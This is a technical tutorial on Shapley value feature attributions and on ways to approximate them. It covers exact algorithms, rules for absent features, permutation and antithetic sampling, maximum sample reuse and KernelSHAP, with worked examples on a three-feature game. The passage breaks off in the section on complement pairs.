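# Approximating Shapley value feature attributions and combining the estimates

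## What Shapley value attributions are and why they are approximated

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by assigning a number to each input feature. The number is positive if the feature raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. Suppose a model uses census data to estimate how likely a person is to earn more than 50,000 dollars a year. An attribution for one person might give +0.20 to schooling and −0.03 to age, and the numbers would be different for another person.

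Shapley value attributions are based on a rule from cooperative game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earns together. In machine learning, the players are the features and the earnings are the prediction. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) counted 24 distinct algorithms for computing these attributions and traced the large number to two difficulties. The first is deciding what the model's output is when some of its inputs are missing. The second is that the number of steps in the exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of features.

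### The formula

Let $D = \{1, \dots, d\}$ be the features of the input. A coalition $S$ is a subset of $D$, the features that count as present. The value function $v$ gives the model's output $v(S)$ when only the features in $S$ are present, so $v(D)$ is the ordinary prediction and $v(\emptyset)$ is the output with no information about this input, often an average prediction. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ that lacks it is the change $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. This change usually depends on which features are already there, and the Shapley value is a weighted average of it over all such coalitions:

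$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The weights make more sense if the features arrive one at a time in a random order. Write $\mathrm{Pre}_i(\pi)$ for the features that come before $i$ in order $\pi$. The Shapley value is then the plain average of $i$'s marginal contribution over all $d!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl[v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(\pi) \cup \{i\}) - v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(\pi))\bigr]$$

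*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that the two forms agree by counting orders. The members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ ways before $i$, and the remaining features can follow in $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways, so $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!$ orders have exactly the members of $S$ before $i$. Shapley values also solve a weighted least-squares problem, and the regression estimators are based on this third form.

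### A game with three features

Take a model with three features and these values:

| Coalition | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1,2 | 1,3 | 2,3 | 1,2,3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 13 |

Features 1 and 2 are worth more together than apart, and feature 3 adds something only when both of the others are present. There are six orders of arrival, each with its own marginal contributions:

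| Order | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 1 |

The Shapley values are (7, 5, 1). The subset form gives the same answer. For feature 1, the weighted sum of marginal contributions to the coalitions ∅, {2}, {3} and {2,3}, in that order, is (1/3)(4) + (1/6)(8) + (1/6)(4) + (1/3)(11) = 7.

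### The four axioms

The case for this particular average rests on four properties:

- Efficiency: the attributions sum to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$. In the example, 7 + 5 + 1 = 13.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them get equal attributions.
- Null player: a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

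According to the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Shapley himself used three axioms. His efficiency axiom applied to any coalition containing every feature that has an effect, and the null-player property follows from that.

No other rule satisfies all four axioms, and the three-feature game shows why. It is the sum of four simpler games. The first has value 4 if feature 1 is present, the second has value 2 if feature 2 is present, the third has value 4 if features 1 and 2 are both present, and the fourth has value 3 if all three are present. Each has value 0 otherwise. In each simpler game, the null-player axiom gives 0 to any feature whose presence is not required, while symmetry and efficiency together imply an equal split among the required features. By linearity, we can add the results, so feature 1 gets 4 + 4/2 + 3/3 = 7, feature 2 gets 2 + 4/2 + 3/3 = 5, and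 feature 3 gets 3/3 = 1. Every value function with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ is a sum of such games, and adding a constant to $v$ does not change marginal contributions, so the axioms determine the attributions for every game.

### Why the exact calculation is expensive

The example had three features and needed eight values of $v$, one for each coalition. Each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions, since every existing coalition can occur with or without it, so $d$ features have $2^d$ coalitions. Twenty features have 1,048,576 coalitions and thirty have more than a billion. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact evaluation at about 20 features.

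No coalition can safely be skipped, because every $v(S)$ enters every feature's formula with a nonzero weight. In the example, raising only $v(1,3)$ from 4 to 5 changes the attributions from (7, 5, 1) to about (7.17, 4.67, 1.17). With a black-box model, a missing value cannot be worked out from the other seven.

Computation is usually measured in model evaluations, where one evaluation is one call to $v$. A single call can require many predictions. If $v$ averages the prediction over 100 background rows, an exact explanation with 20 features takes about 105 million predictions.

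### Models that permit exact computation

The structure of some models makes most of this work unnecessary. In a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$, switching feature $i$ from its background mean $\mu_i$ to its actual value $x_i$ changes the output by $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, regardless of the other features' values. Every marginal contribution of the feature equals this amount, so its Shapley value does too.

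The output at one leaf of a decision tree depends only on the features tested on the path to it, so an algorithm can solve a small game at each leaf and add the results, first over leaves and then over trees. The TreeSHAP algorithms work this way. According to Chen and colleagues, the interventional version gives exact values in time proportional to the size of the tree and the number of background rows. Path-dependent TreeSHAP handles an absent feature by following both branches of a split and weighting each by the share of training examples that took it. In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein and colleagues (2026) rewrote the path-dependent version as an integral and found that evaluating the integrand at eight fixed points was enough for machine precision. On 12 benchmarks, their method ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on ordinary processors.

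A similar integral works for product games, in which each present feature multiplies the output by its own factor, $v(S) = \prod_{j \in S} u_j$. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, start by including every feature other than $i$ independently with probability $t$. The expected product is then a product of simple terms, and averaging over $t$ recovers the Shapley weights:

$$\phi_i = (u_i - 1)\int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - t + t\,u_j)\,dt$$

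The integrand is a polynomial of degree at most $d-1$, so a weighted sum of its values at $\lceil d/2 \rceil$ well-chosen points gives the integral exactly. With two features and factors 2 and 3, the single point $t = 1/2$ is enough to give 2 to feature 1 and 3 to feature 2, which add up to 6 − 1. Weighted sums of such games cover Cox survival models, log-link regression, product-kernel machines and trees. On a survival problem with 396,065 features, the exact version took about five minutes of GPU time per explanation, and a tolerance of one millionth per feature cut that to 0.36 seconds.

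*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) adds Gaussian processes, graph neural networks and nearest-neighbour data valuation to the list of cases with exact algorithms. Many models that people want to explain are still not on the list. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that the problem is NP-hard or worse for several kinds of neural network, which in practice rules out a fast exact algorithm for all such networks. Their result holds even for the simplest treatment of absent features, a fixed replacement value. For tree ensembles, they found that computing exact values is tractable if the ensemble outputs a numerical score and the replacement rule ignores the present features, but intractable if the ensemble outputs a class by vote.

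### What counts as an absent feature

A trained model normally needs a value for every input, so $v(S)$ has no meaning until someone chooses what to put in place of the missing ones. Three rules dominate:

- The baseline rule copies absent features from one fixed reference input.
- The marginal rule draws them from the data without regard to the present features, and averages the predictions.
- The conditional rule also averages, but draws them from the distribution they have given the present features.

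The rules define different games, which have different exact Shapley values. Even the choice of reference input, or baseline, can change the values. Sarpong and Commey use the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2). With a baseline of (1, 0), they are (0, 1) because feature 1 already has its final value and only feature 2 changes the output.

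A larger disagreement comes from correlated features. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a moving company whose hiring model recommends every man and no one else, regardless of whether the applicant is a good lifter. In this example, 90 percent of applicants are men, and every good lifter is a man. For a man who lifts well, the marginal rule gives 0.10 to sex and 0 to lifting, because knowing that he is a man raises the expected score from 0.9 to 1 and knowing that he lifts well changes nothing. Under the conditional rule, knowing that he lifts well implies that he is a man, so either fact alone raises the expected score to 1 and each feature gets 0.05. Both calculations are exact, but the rules differ on whether a feature the model never uses should get credit for the information it carries about one the model does use.

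The marginal answer is the useful one here for an auditor who wants to know what the model computes, because the conditional answer hides the fact that the model selects on sex alone. But Chen and colleagues point out that the conditional rule can reveal when a model depends on a protected characteristic through features correlated with it.

Fixing the rule determines the Shapley values, which are the target explanation, T. Approximation error is the distance between an estimate and T. More computation can shrink that distance, but it does not affect whether T is the right explanation to estimate.

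In practice, a third error occurs between the two, because $v$ itself is often an estimate. The marginal rule needs a background sample, and Mohammadi and colleagues' guarantee for product games explicitly excludes the error from using a finite one. The conditional rule is even harder to estimate. In an example from Chen and colleagues, hardly anyone in a dataset is exactly 5.879 feet tall, so an average over exact matches may rest on one or two people. Most methods fit an auxiliary model instead. Path-dependent TreeSHAP returns the same numbers on every run, but it is a biased estimator of conditional Shapley values because the tree's splits only roughly approximate the conditional distribution.

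### Measuring the error of an estimate

Let $\hat\phi_i$ be an estimate of $\phi_i$. Its bias is $\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi_i] - \phi_i$, the part of the error that remains on average over repeated runs. Its variance measures how far single runs scatter around their own average. The mean squared error combines them:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi_i - \phi_i)^2\bigr] = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi_i] - \phi_i\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)$$

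Researchers usually average this over features and over many inputs.

In the three-feature game, feature 1 has the exact value 7. Suppose an estimator draws one of the six orders at random and returns feature 1's marginal contribution, which is 4, 8 or 11 depending on the order. These contributions average 7 over the six orders, so the estimator has zero bias, and its variance is 10. Suppose a second estimator always returns 6. Its bias is −1 and its variance is zero, so its mean squared error is 1, compared with 10 for the first. The biased estimator is therefore better when only one order can be evaluated. Averaging 20 independent orders reduces the first estimator's mean squared error to 0.5, which is lower than the second's because repeated runs leave that at 1.

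Mean squared error depends on the scale of the predictions, and many users only look at which features rank highest. Spearman rank correlation measures agreement in ordering. It is the ordinary correlation between the features' ranks in the estimate and in the target, and it is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The two measures can disagree about which estimate is better. For the target (7, 5, 1), the estimate (14, 10, 2) has a rank correlation of 1 and a mean squared error of 25. The estimate (4, 6, 3), from the single order 1, 2, 3, has a mean squared error of 4.67 but swaps the top two features, so its rank correlation is 0.5.

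A fair comparison also gives each sampling method the same number of model evaluations, since almost any of them looks good with enough. Measuring their error requires the true Shapley values, which exact algorithms can provide for some models. Chen and colleagues tested sampling methods on tree ensembles with 10, 79 and 280 features because TreeSHAP could compute the true values. For neural networks, the reference is usually a much longer run of an approximate method, which has some error of its own.

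An explanation that closely approximates Shapley values does not necessarily help the people who use it. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict Shapley attributions under eight rules for handling absent features, then tested them with 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, across 3,735 case reviews. The predicted attributions were close to their reference values. With a baseline of zero, the top-ranked feature matched in about 90 percent of cases. None of the eight versions improved reviewers' performance over a control condition with no explanation, but reviewers who saw explanations were more confident in their decisions. Because the attributions were so accurate, approximation error probably does not explain the lack of benefit.

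## Estimating Shapley values by sampling feature orders and coalitions

A Shapley value is an average over all $d!$ orders in which the features can arrive, so averaging over a random sample of orders estimates it. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, trace this method to a 1960 study by Mann and Shapley of voting games based on the electoral college. For feature attributions, it is usually called permutation sampling, but also Shapley Value Sampling, or SVS-m when it averages m orders.

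### Permutation sampling

The procedure for explaining one prediction has four steps:

1. Evaluate $v(\emptyset)$.
2. Draw an order of the features, with all $d!$ orders equally likely.
3. Add the features one at a time in that order, evaluate $v$ after each addition, and record the marginal contribution of the feature just added.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $m$ orders, then average each feature's $m$ contributions.

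If $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$ are the sampled orders and $\Delta_i(\pi)$ is feature $i$'s marginal contribution in order $\pi$, the estimate is

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \Delta_i(\pi_k).$$

Each order takes $d$ evaluations, and $v(\emptyset)$ takes one more for the whole run, so $m$ orders take $md + 1$. This is about half the $2md$ needed to compute every contribution separately, because the value after adding one feature is also the value before adding the next. Every order also ends at $v(D)$, so storing this value reduces the total to $m(d-1)+2$. With 20 features, 100 orders take about 2,000 evaluations, compared with more than a million for the exact calculation.

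The estimates also satisfy efficiency for any number of orders. In the three-feature game, the order 1, 2, 3 gives the contributions 4 − 0, 10 − 4 and 13 − 10, which sum to 13 − 0 because the intermediate values cancel. The contributions in every other order have the same sum.

Permutation sampling has no bias. Each order has probability $1/d!$, so the expected value of $\Delta_i(\pi)$ is the plain average over all orders, which is the definition of $\phi_i$. Averaging $m$ such contributions does not change the expected value. If $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of feature $i$'s contribution across orders, and the sampled orders are independent, then

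$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{m}.$$

The game's exact Shapley values are (7, 5, 1), and the order 1, 2, 3 gives the estimate (4, 6, 3). Its squared error, summed over the three features, is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. The order 2, 1, 3 also has a squared error of 14, and each of the other four orders has 26, so the expected squared error of one random order is 22. Averaging the estimates from $m$ independent random orders reduces it to $22/m$.

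The typical size of the error is the square root of the variance, so it falls only as $1/\sqrt{m}$. Halving it takes four times as many orders, and gaining one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many.

### How many orders are enough

Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random numbers is likely to be from its expected value, gives a guarantee for any model. If the values of $v$ span a range of width $r$, every marginal contribution lies between $-r$ and $r$. All $d$ estimates are then within $\varepsilon$ of their exact values with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

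$$m \ge \frac{2r^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}.$$

For a model that outputs a probability, with 20 features, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, this comes to 5,348 orders, or about 107,000 evaluations. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), where the players are training examples instead of features, bounds the Euclidean distance between the whole estimated vector and the exact one. That bound requires $d$ times as many orders, which in this example means about 2.1 million evaluations, twice as many as the exact calculation needs.

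These bounds are pessimistic because they allow for contributions that vary across the full range. If a feature's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.1, sixteen orders give a standard error of 0.025 and a 95 percent interval of roughly ±0.05. The contributions already recorded are enough to estimate the standard deviation, and *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) suggests monitoring it during the run. The interval can be too narrow if a feature matters only in rare coalitions that the sample has missed.

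Sampling can also replace the average over background rows. Merrick and Taly showed that Shapley values under the marginal rule are averages of the values for single reference rows. A program can therefore draw a new row with each order and use it for the whole walk, so each step takes one prediction instead of, say, 100. The estimate is still unbiased, but differences between rows now add to its variance. A confidence interval computed from the recorded contributions accounts for the randomness in both orders and rows. Efficiency now holds only approximately, because the attributions sum to the prediction minus the average output for the sampled rows, not for the full background set.

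### Pairing each order with its reverse

Antithetic sampling is a simple change that makes permutation sampling much more accurate on many models. After going through the features in a random order, the program goes through them in reverse and averages the two estimates.

The three-feature game has three such pairs:

| Pair | Average contributions | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 | (7.5, 4, 1.5) | (0.5, −1, 0.5) |
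| 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1 | (7.5, 5.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) |
| 2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2 | (6, 5.5, 1.5) | (−1, 0.5, 0.5) |

Every pair has a squared error of exactly 1.5, compared with an expected 11 for two independent orders. It would take 15 independent orders to do as well.

This happens because the game is the sum of four simpler games, and averaging an order with its reverse is exact for all but the three-way term. The two games that involve a single feature give the same result in every order. The 4 for having features 1 and 2 together goes to whichever arrives later. Reversing the order gives it to the other one, so each gets 2 on average, which is the exact split. The 3 from the three-way term goes to the last feature in each order. Averaging an order with its reverse therefore gives 1.5 to the first and last features and nothing to the middle one, when each should get 1.

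Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved in general that if no interaction involves more than two features, any single order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values. The result also applies to part of a model. In one of their examples, features 1 and 2 interact only with each other, while features 3, 4 and 5 enter through an exponential function. One pair of orders gave the exact attributions for features 1 and 2, −0.8153 and −0.1830, but it gave 1.48 for feature 4, whose exact value is 0.60.

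For a general model, the gain depends on the correlation $\rho_i$ between feature $i$'s contribution in an order and its contribution in the reverse. With $m$ orders in total, arranged in $m/2$ independent pairs,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{m}\,(1+\rho_i).$$

In the game, $\rho_i$ is −0.9 for features 1 and 2 and −0.5 for feature 3. Each pair must count as one observation in the standard error of the paired estimate, because its two orders are not independent.

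Pairing helps less when the important interactions involve many features. One example is a model with $d$ features whose output is 1 if all of them are present and 0 otherwise. Averaging over two independent orders gives an expected squared error of $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{2d}$, and averaging over a pair gives $\tfrac12 - \tfrac1d$. Pairing therefore halves the error with three features, but only reduces it from 0.475 to 0.45 with 20.

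*Climate-model factor separation* points out that pairing an order with its reverse can even raise the variance, which happens when the two estimates are positively correlated. A clear example is a majority rule, where the model outputs 1 when at least two of its three features are present. The middle feature in the order gets all the credit, and reversing the order leaves it in the middle. The second walk therefore gives the same estimate as the first, and the squared error stays at 2/3, whereas two independent orders would have reduced it to 1/3.

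Such cases seem uncommon in practice, although the gain from pairing varies. *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023), which divides a regression's accuracy among its input variables, found that pairing often made convergence more than twice as fast on well-conditioned data. Pairing helped little when the covariance matrix was poorly conditioned, as it is when some variables are nearly combinations of others.

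### Stratifying by coalition size

A feature's contribution often depends on how many features are already present. Stratified sampling removes this source of variance by estimating the average contribution separately for each coalition size. In a random order, feature $i$ is equally likely to have $0, 1, \dots, d-1$ features before it, so its Shapley value is the plain average of these $d$ averages.

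Feature 1 in the game contributes 4 when it comes first, 4 or 8 when it comes second, and 11 when it comes third, so its contribution varies only in the second position. One draw from each position gives an estimate with a variance of 0.44, compared with 3.33 for three independent draws. Stratification gives the exact answer for the majority rule, where pairing fails completely, because a feature's contribution depends only on its position. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) credits Maleki and colleagues (2013) with the general point that stratification works well when the contributions within each group are similar.

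The drawback is that the method has $d^2$ groups across all features. The version that Mitchell and colleagues tested needs at least $2d^2$ samples to return any estimates, which is 22,898 samples for a dataset with 107 features. They therefore left it out of their comparisons on the two largest tabular datasets.

A related method, adaptive sampling, divides the budget among features instead of among coalition sizes. It estimates each feature separately and takes more samples for those whose contributions vary most. It therefore can't reuse evaluations from one feature to the next, as walking through an order does, and its estimates no longer satisfy efficiency automatically. Chen and colleagues describe a correction that spreads the difference between the required total and the sum of the estimates evenly over the features. This never moves the estimates further from the exact values in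 Euclidean distance, and it adds no bias.

### Sampling coalitions and reusing every evaluation

An estimator can also sample coalitions directly. Write $w_s = s!\,(d-s-1)!/d!$ for the Shapley weight of a coalition with $s$ members. If the program draws coalitions $S_1, \dots, S_n$ without feature $i$ from some distribution $q$, then

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{w_{|S_k|}}{q(S_k)}\,\bigl[v(S_k\cup\{i\}) - v(S_k)\bigr]$$

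has no bias as long as $q$ gives every coalition some chance. The ratio $w/q$ is an importance weight, which makes up for coalitions that $q$ draws too often or too rarely.

The variance depends heavily on $q$. Drawing a size uniformly from 0 to $d-1$ and then a random coalition of that size makes every ratio equal to 1. Drawing uniformly from all coalitions works poorly because the ratios vary widely. With 20 features, the ratio is about 0.28 for a coalition of ten features and about 26,000 for the empty one. Most runs never draw the empty coalition, and the rare run that does gives an estimate that is far off.

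This estimator spends two evaluations on one contribution of one feature. The maximum sample reuse estimator, or MSR, makes each evaluation count for all of them. It starts by separating the Shapley formula into coalitions that contain $i$, which enter with a plus sign, and coalitions that do not, which enter with a minus sign:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\ni i} w_{|S|-1}\,v(S) \;-\; \sum_{S\not\ni i} w_{|S|}\,v(S).$$

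Every coalition belongs to one of the two sums for every feature. A single sample from a distribution $q$ over all coalitions therefore serves all $d$ features at once:

$$\hat\phi_i^{\,\mathrm{MSR}} = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n} v(S_k)\,\frac{w_{|S_k|-1}\,\mathbf 1[i\in S_k] - w_{|S_k|}\,\mathbf 1[i\notin S_k]}{q(S_k)}.$$

Here $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $w_{-1} = w_d = 0$. In permutation sampling, by comparison, each evaluation contributes to the estimates for at most two features, the one just added and the one added next.

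MSR has a higher variance than estimators based on marginal contributions. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, explain that the variance of MSR depends on the squared values $v(S)^2$, while the variance of those estimators depends on the squared differences $[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)]^2$. In a model with many features, adding one usually changes the output by much less than the size of the output.

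*Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of MSR that computes the terms for $v(\emptyset)$ and $v(D)$ exactly and samples only the coalitions in between. The three-feature game has six of these, all equally likely. Every feature's estimate starts from $[v(D)-v(\emptyset)]/d = 13/3$. A sampled coalition then adds $(d-|S|)\,v(S)$ to each feature it contains and subtracts $|S|\,v(S)$ from each of the others. If the sample is {1, 2}, with a value of 10, the estimate is about (14.3, 14.3, −15.7). The estimates average (7, 5, 1) over the six coalitions, but their expected squared error is 121 with one sampled coalition and 61 with two. One random order also takes two evaluations besides $v(\emptyset)$ and $v(D)$, and its expected squared error is 22.

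Adding 100 to every value in the game would change neither the Shapley values nor the permutation estimates, but it would raise the error of MSR with two coalitions from 61 to about 32,000. If the program could subtract the average of the six intermediate values, about 3.67, before sampling, the error would fall to 20, slightly below that of the single order. Most of MSR's disadvantage therefore comes from the overall level of $v$. Estimators that first subtract a fitted surrogate extend this idea.

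### Measured comparisons

The experiments by Witter and colleagues include both kinds of estimator. On datasets with at least 30 features, they explained random forests, for which they could compute exact values, and gave each method $40d$ evaluations. That is enough for about 40 orders. The error is the squared distance between the estimated and exact attributions as a fraction of the squared length of the exact vector:

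| Estimator | Use of evaluations | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeightedSHAP | walks through random orders | 0.0027 | 0.0010 |
| Weighted Sampling Lift | two evaluations for one feature | 0.0064 | 0.0014 |
| One sample Fits All | each evaluation serves all features | 0.060 | 0.063 |
| ARM | each evaluation serves all features | 0.154 | 0.122 |

The two reuse estimators had mean errors 22 and 57 times as large as that of the estimator based on orders. The comparison slightly disadvantages One sample Fits All, which is designed to estimate a whole family of attribution rules from a single sample, not only Shapley values. Still, the gap is so wide that the benefit of reuse alone clearly does not outweigh its variance at this budget. The difference between the first two rows is about what we would expect, since walking through an order halves the number of evaluations per contribution.

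Mitchell and colleagues compared ways of choosing the orders. They trained boosted trees on six tabular datasets with 8 to 107 features and compared the estimates for ten rows of each with exact values from TreeSHAP. Of the five existing methods, pairing each order with its reverse had the lowest error on every dataset. The most reliable of the new methods they tested treats orders as points on a sphere and samples groups of $2(d-1)$ points in perpendicular and opposite directions. On all six datasets, it matched pairing with small samples and had lower error with larger ones. Kernel herding, which picks each new order to be unlike the earlier ones, has a theoretical error that falls as $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$. It did well with 8 and 10 features but had higher error than pairing with 90 and 107, and it took 242 seconds to choose 1,000 orders of 200 features.

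The number of features can also change which method is best. In tests by Chen and colleagues, adaptive sampling was among the fastest methods to converge on the dataset with 280 features. They suspected this was because many of those features hardly matter, so a method that samples every feature equally wastes most of its samples. To check, they added 100 irrelevant features to a dataset with 10, which slowed convergence, but least for the adaptive methods. A paired version of KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression, did best on the original 10 features and on another dataset with 79.

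Regression also did better in more recent comparisons that accounted for the number of evaluations. In a ten-feature example, Mayer and Wüthrich found that a pair of orders was far more informative than a pair of coalitions in KernelSHAP. But a pair of orders takes about 20 evaluations and a pair of coalitions takes two, and KernelSHAP did better after they adjusted for this. Witter and colleagues ran the standard software versions of both methods on eight datasets with $40d$ evaluations each. The mean error was 0.00148 for permutation sampling and 0.00088 for KernelSHAP, although permutation sampling was more accurate on the breast cancer and real estate data. Leverage SHAP, a newer regression method, had a mean error of 0.00046 and was more accurate than permutation sampling on all eight datasets.

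## Estimating Shapley values by regression

Like maximum sample reuse, regression estimators evaluate randomly drawn coalitions and use every value for all $d$ features. They fit an additive function to those values and take its coefficients as the estimated attributions. This works because the Shapley values are the coefficients of a particular additive fit to $v$.

### The least-squares form

Consider an additive function that starts from $v(\emptyset)$ and adds a fixed amount $\beta_i$ for each feature $i$ that is present. Its weighted squared error over all coalitions except the empty and the full one is

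$$L(\beta)=\sum_{0<|S|<d} k(|S|)\Bigl[v(\emptyset)+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i-v(S)\Bigr]^2,\qquad k(s)=\frac{1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}.$$

The Shapley values are the coefficients that minimize $L$ subject to efficiency, $\sum_i\beta_i=v(D)-v(\emptyset)$. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, trace this theorem to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues. The kernel weights $k(s)$ are largest for coalitions with very few or very many features. FastSHAP, a neural network that predicts Shapley values, trains on the same loss.

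In the three-feature game, $k(1)=k(2)=1/6$, so all six intermediate coalitions have equal weight. Without the efficiency constraint, the best-fitting coefficients are (5.2, 3.2, −0.8), which sum to 7.6 when they should sum to 13. Imposing the constraint adds 1.8 to each coefficient and gives (7, 5, 1), the exact Shapley values.

The constraint always changes every coefficient by the same amount, because any two features appear together in coalitions with the same total weight. Solving the constrained problem gives

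$$\beta_i=\frac{v(D)-v(\emptyset)}{d}+\sum_{0<|S|<d}k(|S|)\,\bigl(d\,\mathbf 1[i\in S]-|S|\bigr)\,v(S).$$

The coefficient of a coalition $S$ is $(d-|S|)\,k(|S|)=(|S|-1)!\,(d-|S|)!/d!$ if $S$ contains $i$, and $-|S|\,k(|S|)=-|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!/d!$ if it does not. These are the weights in the Shapley formula, which proves the theorem.

### KernelSHAP

An exact fit would need $v$ for every coalition, so it would cost as much as the original formula. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, fits the same function to a sample. The label KS-n refers to a run with n sampled coalitions. The basic version has four steps:

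1. Evaluate $v(\emptyset)$ and $v(D)$.
2. Draw $n$ coalitions with probability proportional to $k(|S|)$. This means drawing a size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/[s(d-s)]$ and then a random coalition of that size.
3. Evaluate $v$ for each sampled coalition.
4. Find the coefficients that minimize the average squared error on the sample and satisfy efficiency.

The kernel weights are already in the sampling probabilities, so each draw counts equally in the regression. Write $z_j$ for the vector with a 1 for every feature in the $j$-th sampled coalition $S_j$ and a 0 for every other feature. The solution depends on two sample averages,

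$$\hat A=\frac1n\sum_{j}z_jz_j^{\top},\qquad \hat b=\frac1n\sum_j z_j\,[v(S_j)-v(\emptyset)].$$

Without the constraint, the coefficients would be $\hat A^{-1}\hat b$. The constraint adds a multiple of $\hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones, so that the coefficients have the required sum. Solving this system of $d$ equations usually takes little computation compared with evaluating $v$.

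### Bias and variance

KernelSHAP is generally biased at finite sample sizes because it computes $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ from the same random sample and then, in effect, divides $\hat b$ by $\hat A$. For example, suppose we fit $y=\beta x$ to the points (1, 1) and (2, 4). The least-squares slope is the average of $xy$ divided by the average of $x^2$, or 4.5/2.5 = 1.8. If we instead fit one randomly drawn point, the slope is 1 or 2, which average 1.5. With two independent draws, the expected slope is 1.65, so the bias falls from −0.3 to −0.15. The bias disappears as the sample grows because both averages approach their full-data values.

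Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, removed the bias by using the exact matrix that $\hat A$ estimates. This matrix depends only on the number of features, so only $\hat b$ still requires sampling. In the example, dividing by the known average of 2.5 makes one draw give either 1/2.5 = 0.4 or 8/2.5 = 3.2, which average to the correct value of 1.8. But the mean squared error is 1.96, compared with 0.34 for the ordinary regression.

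The ordinary regression varies less than the unbiased version because random changes in its numerator and denominator partly cancel. If $v$ is exactly additive, KernelSHAP recovers the exact Shapley values from any sample with enough different coalitions to determine the coefficients, while the unbiased version still gives a different answer for each sample. According to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026), unbiased KernelSHAP is equivalent to maximum sample reuse, so it is equally sensitive to the overall level of $v$.

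In practice, removing the bias greatly increased the number of samples needed. Covert and Lee ran KernelSHAP and the unbiased version 250 times each for a prediction on census income data, and found that almost all the error was variance. In their tests on four datasets, the unbiased version needed between 24 and 36 times as many samples as KernelSHAP to reach the same mean squared error on three of them, and about 1,270 times as many on the German credit data. So there is little reason to use the unbiased version for accuracy, although its variance is easier to analyze.

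Covert and Lee also gave KernelSHAP a stopping rule. The program computes several independent estimates, each from a small batch of $m$ coalitions, and multiplies their variance by $m/n$ to predict the variance with all $n$ coalitions. It stops once the largest predicted standard deviation falls to, say, 1 percent of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. The scaling assumes that variance falls as $1/n$, which Covert and Lee observed in experiments but did not prove for KernelSHAP.

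### Complement pairs

KernelSHAP needs fewer samples if it evaluates each sampled coalition $S$ together with its complement $S^c$, the coalition of all the other features. In Covert and Lee's tests, the number needed fell by a factor of 2.5 to 13.7.

Fumagalli and colleagues explain the gain by splitting $v$ into an odd and an even component:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2}.$$

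We can write $v$ as the sum of an odd component, which changes sign when we replace a coalition with its complement, and an even component, which stays the same.

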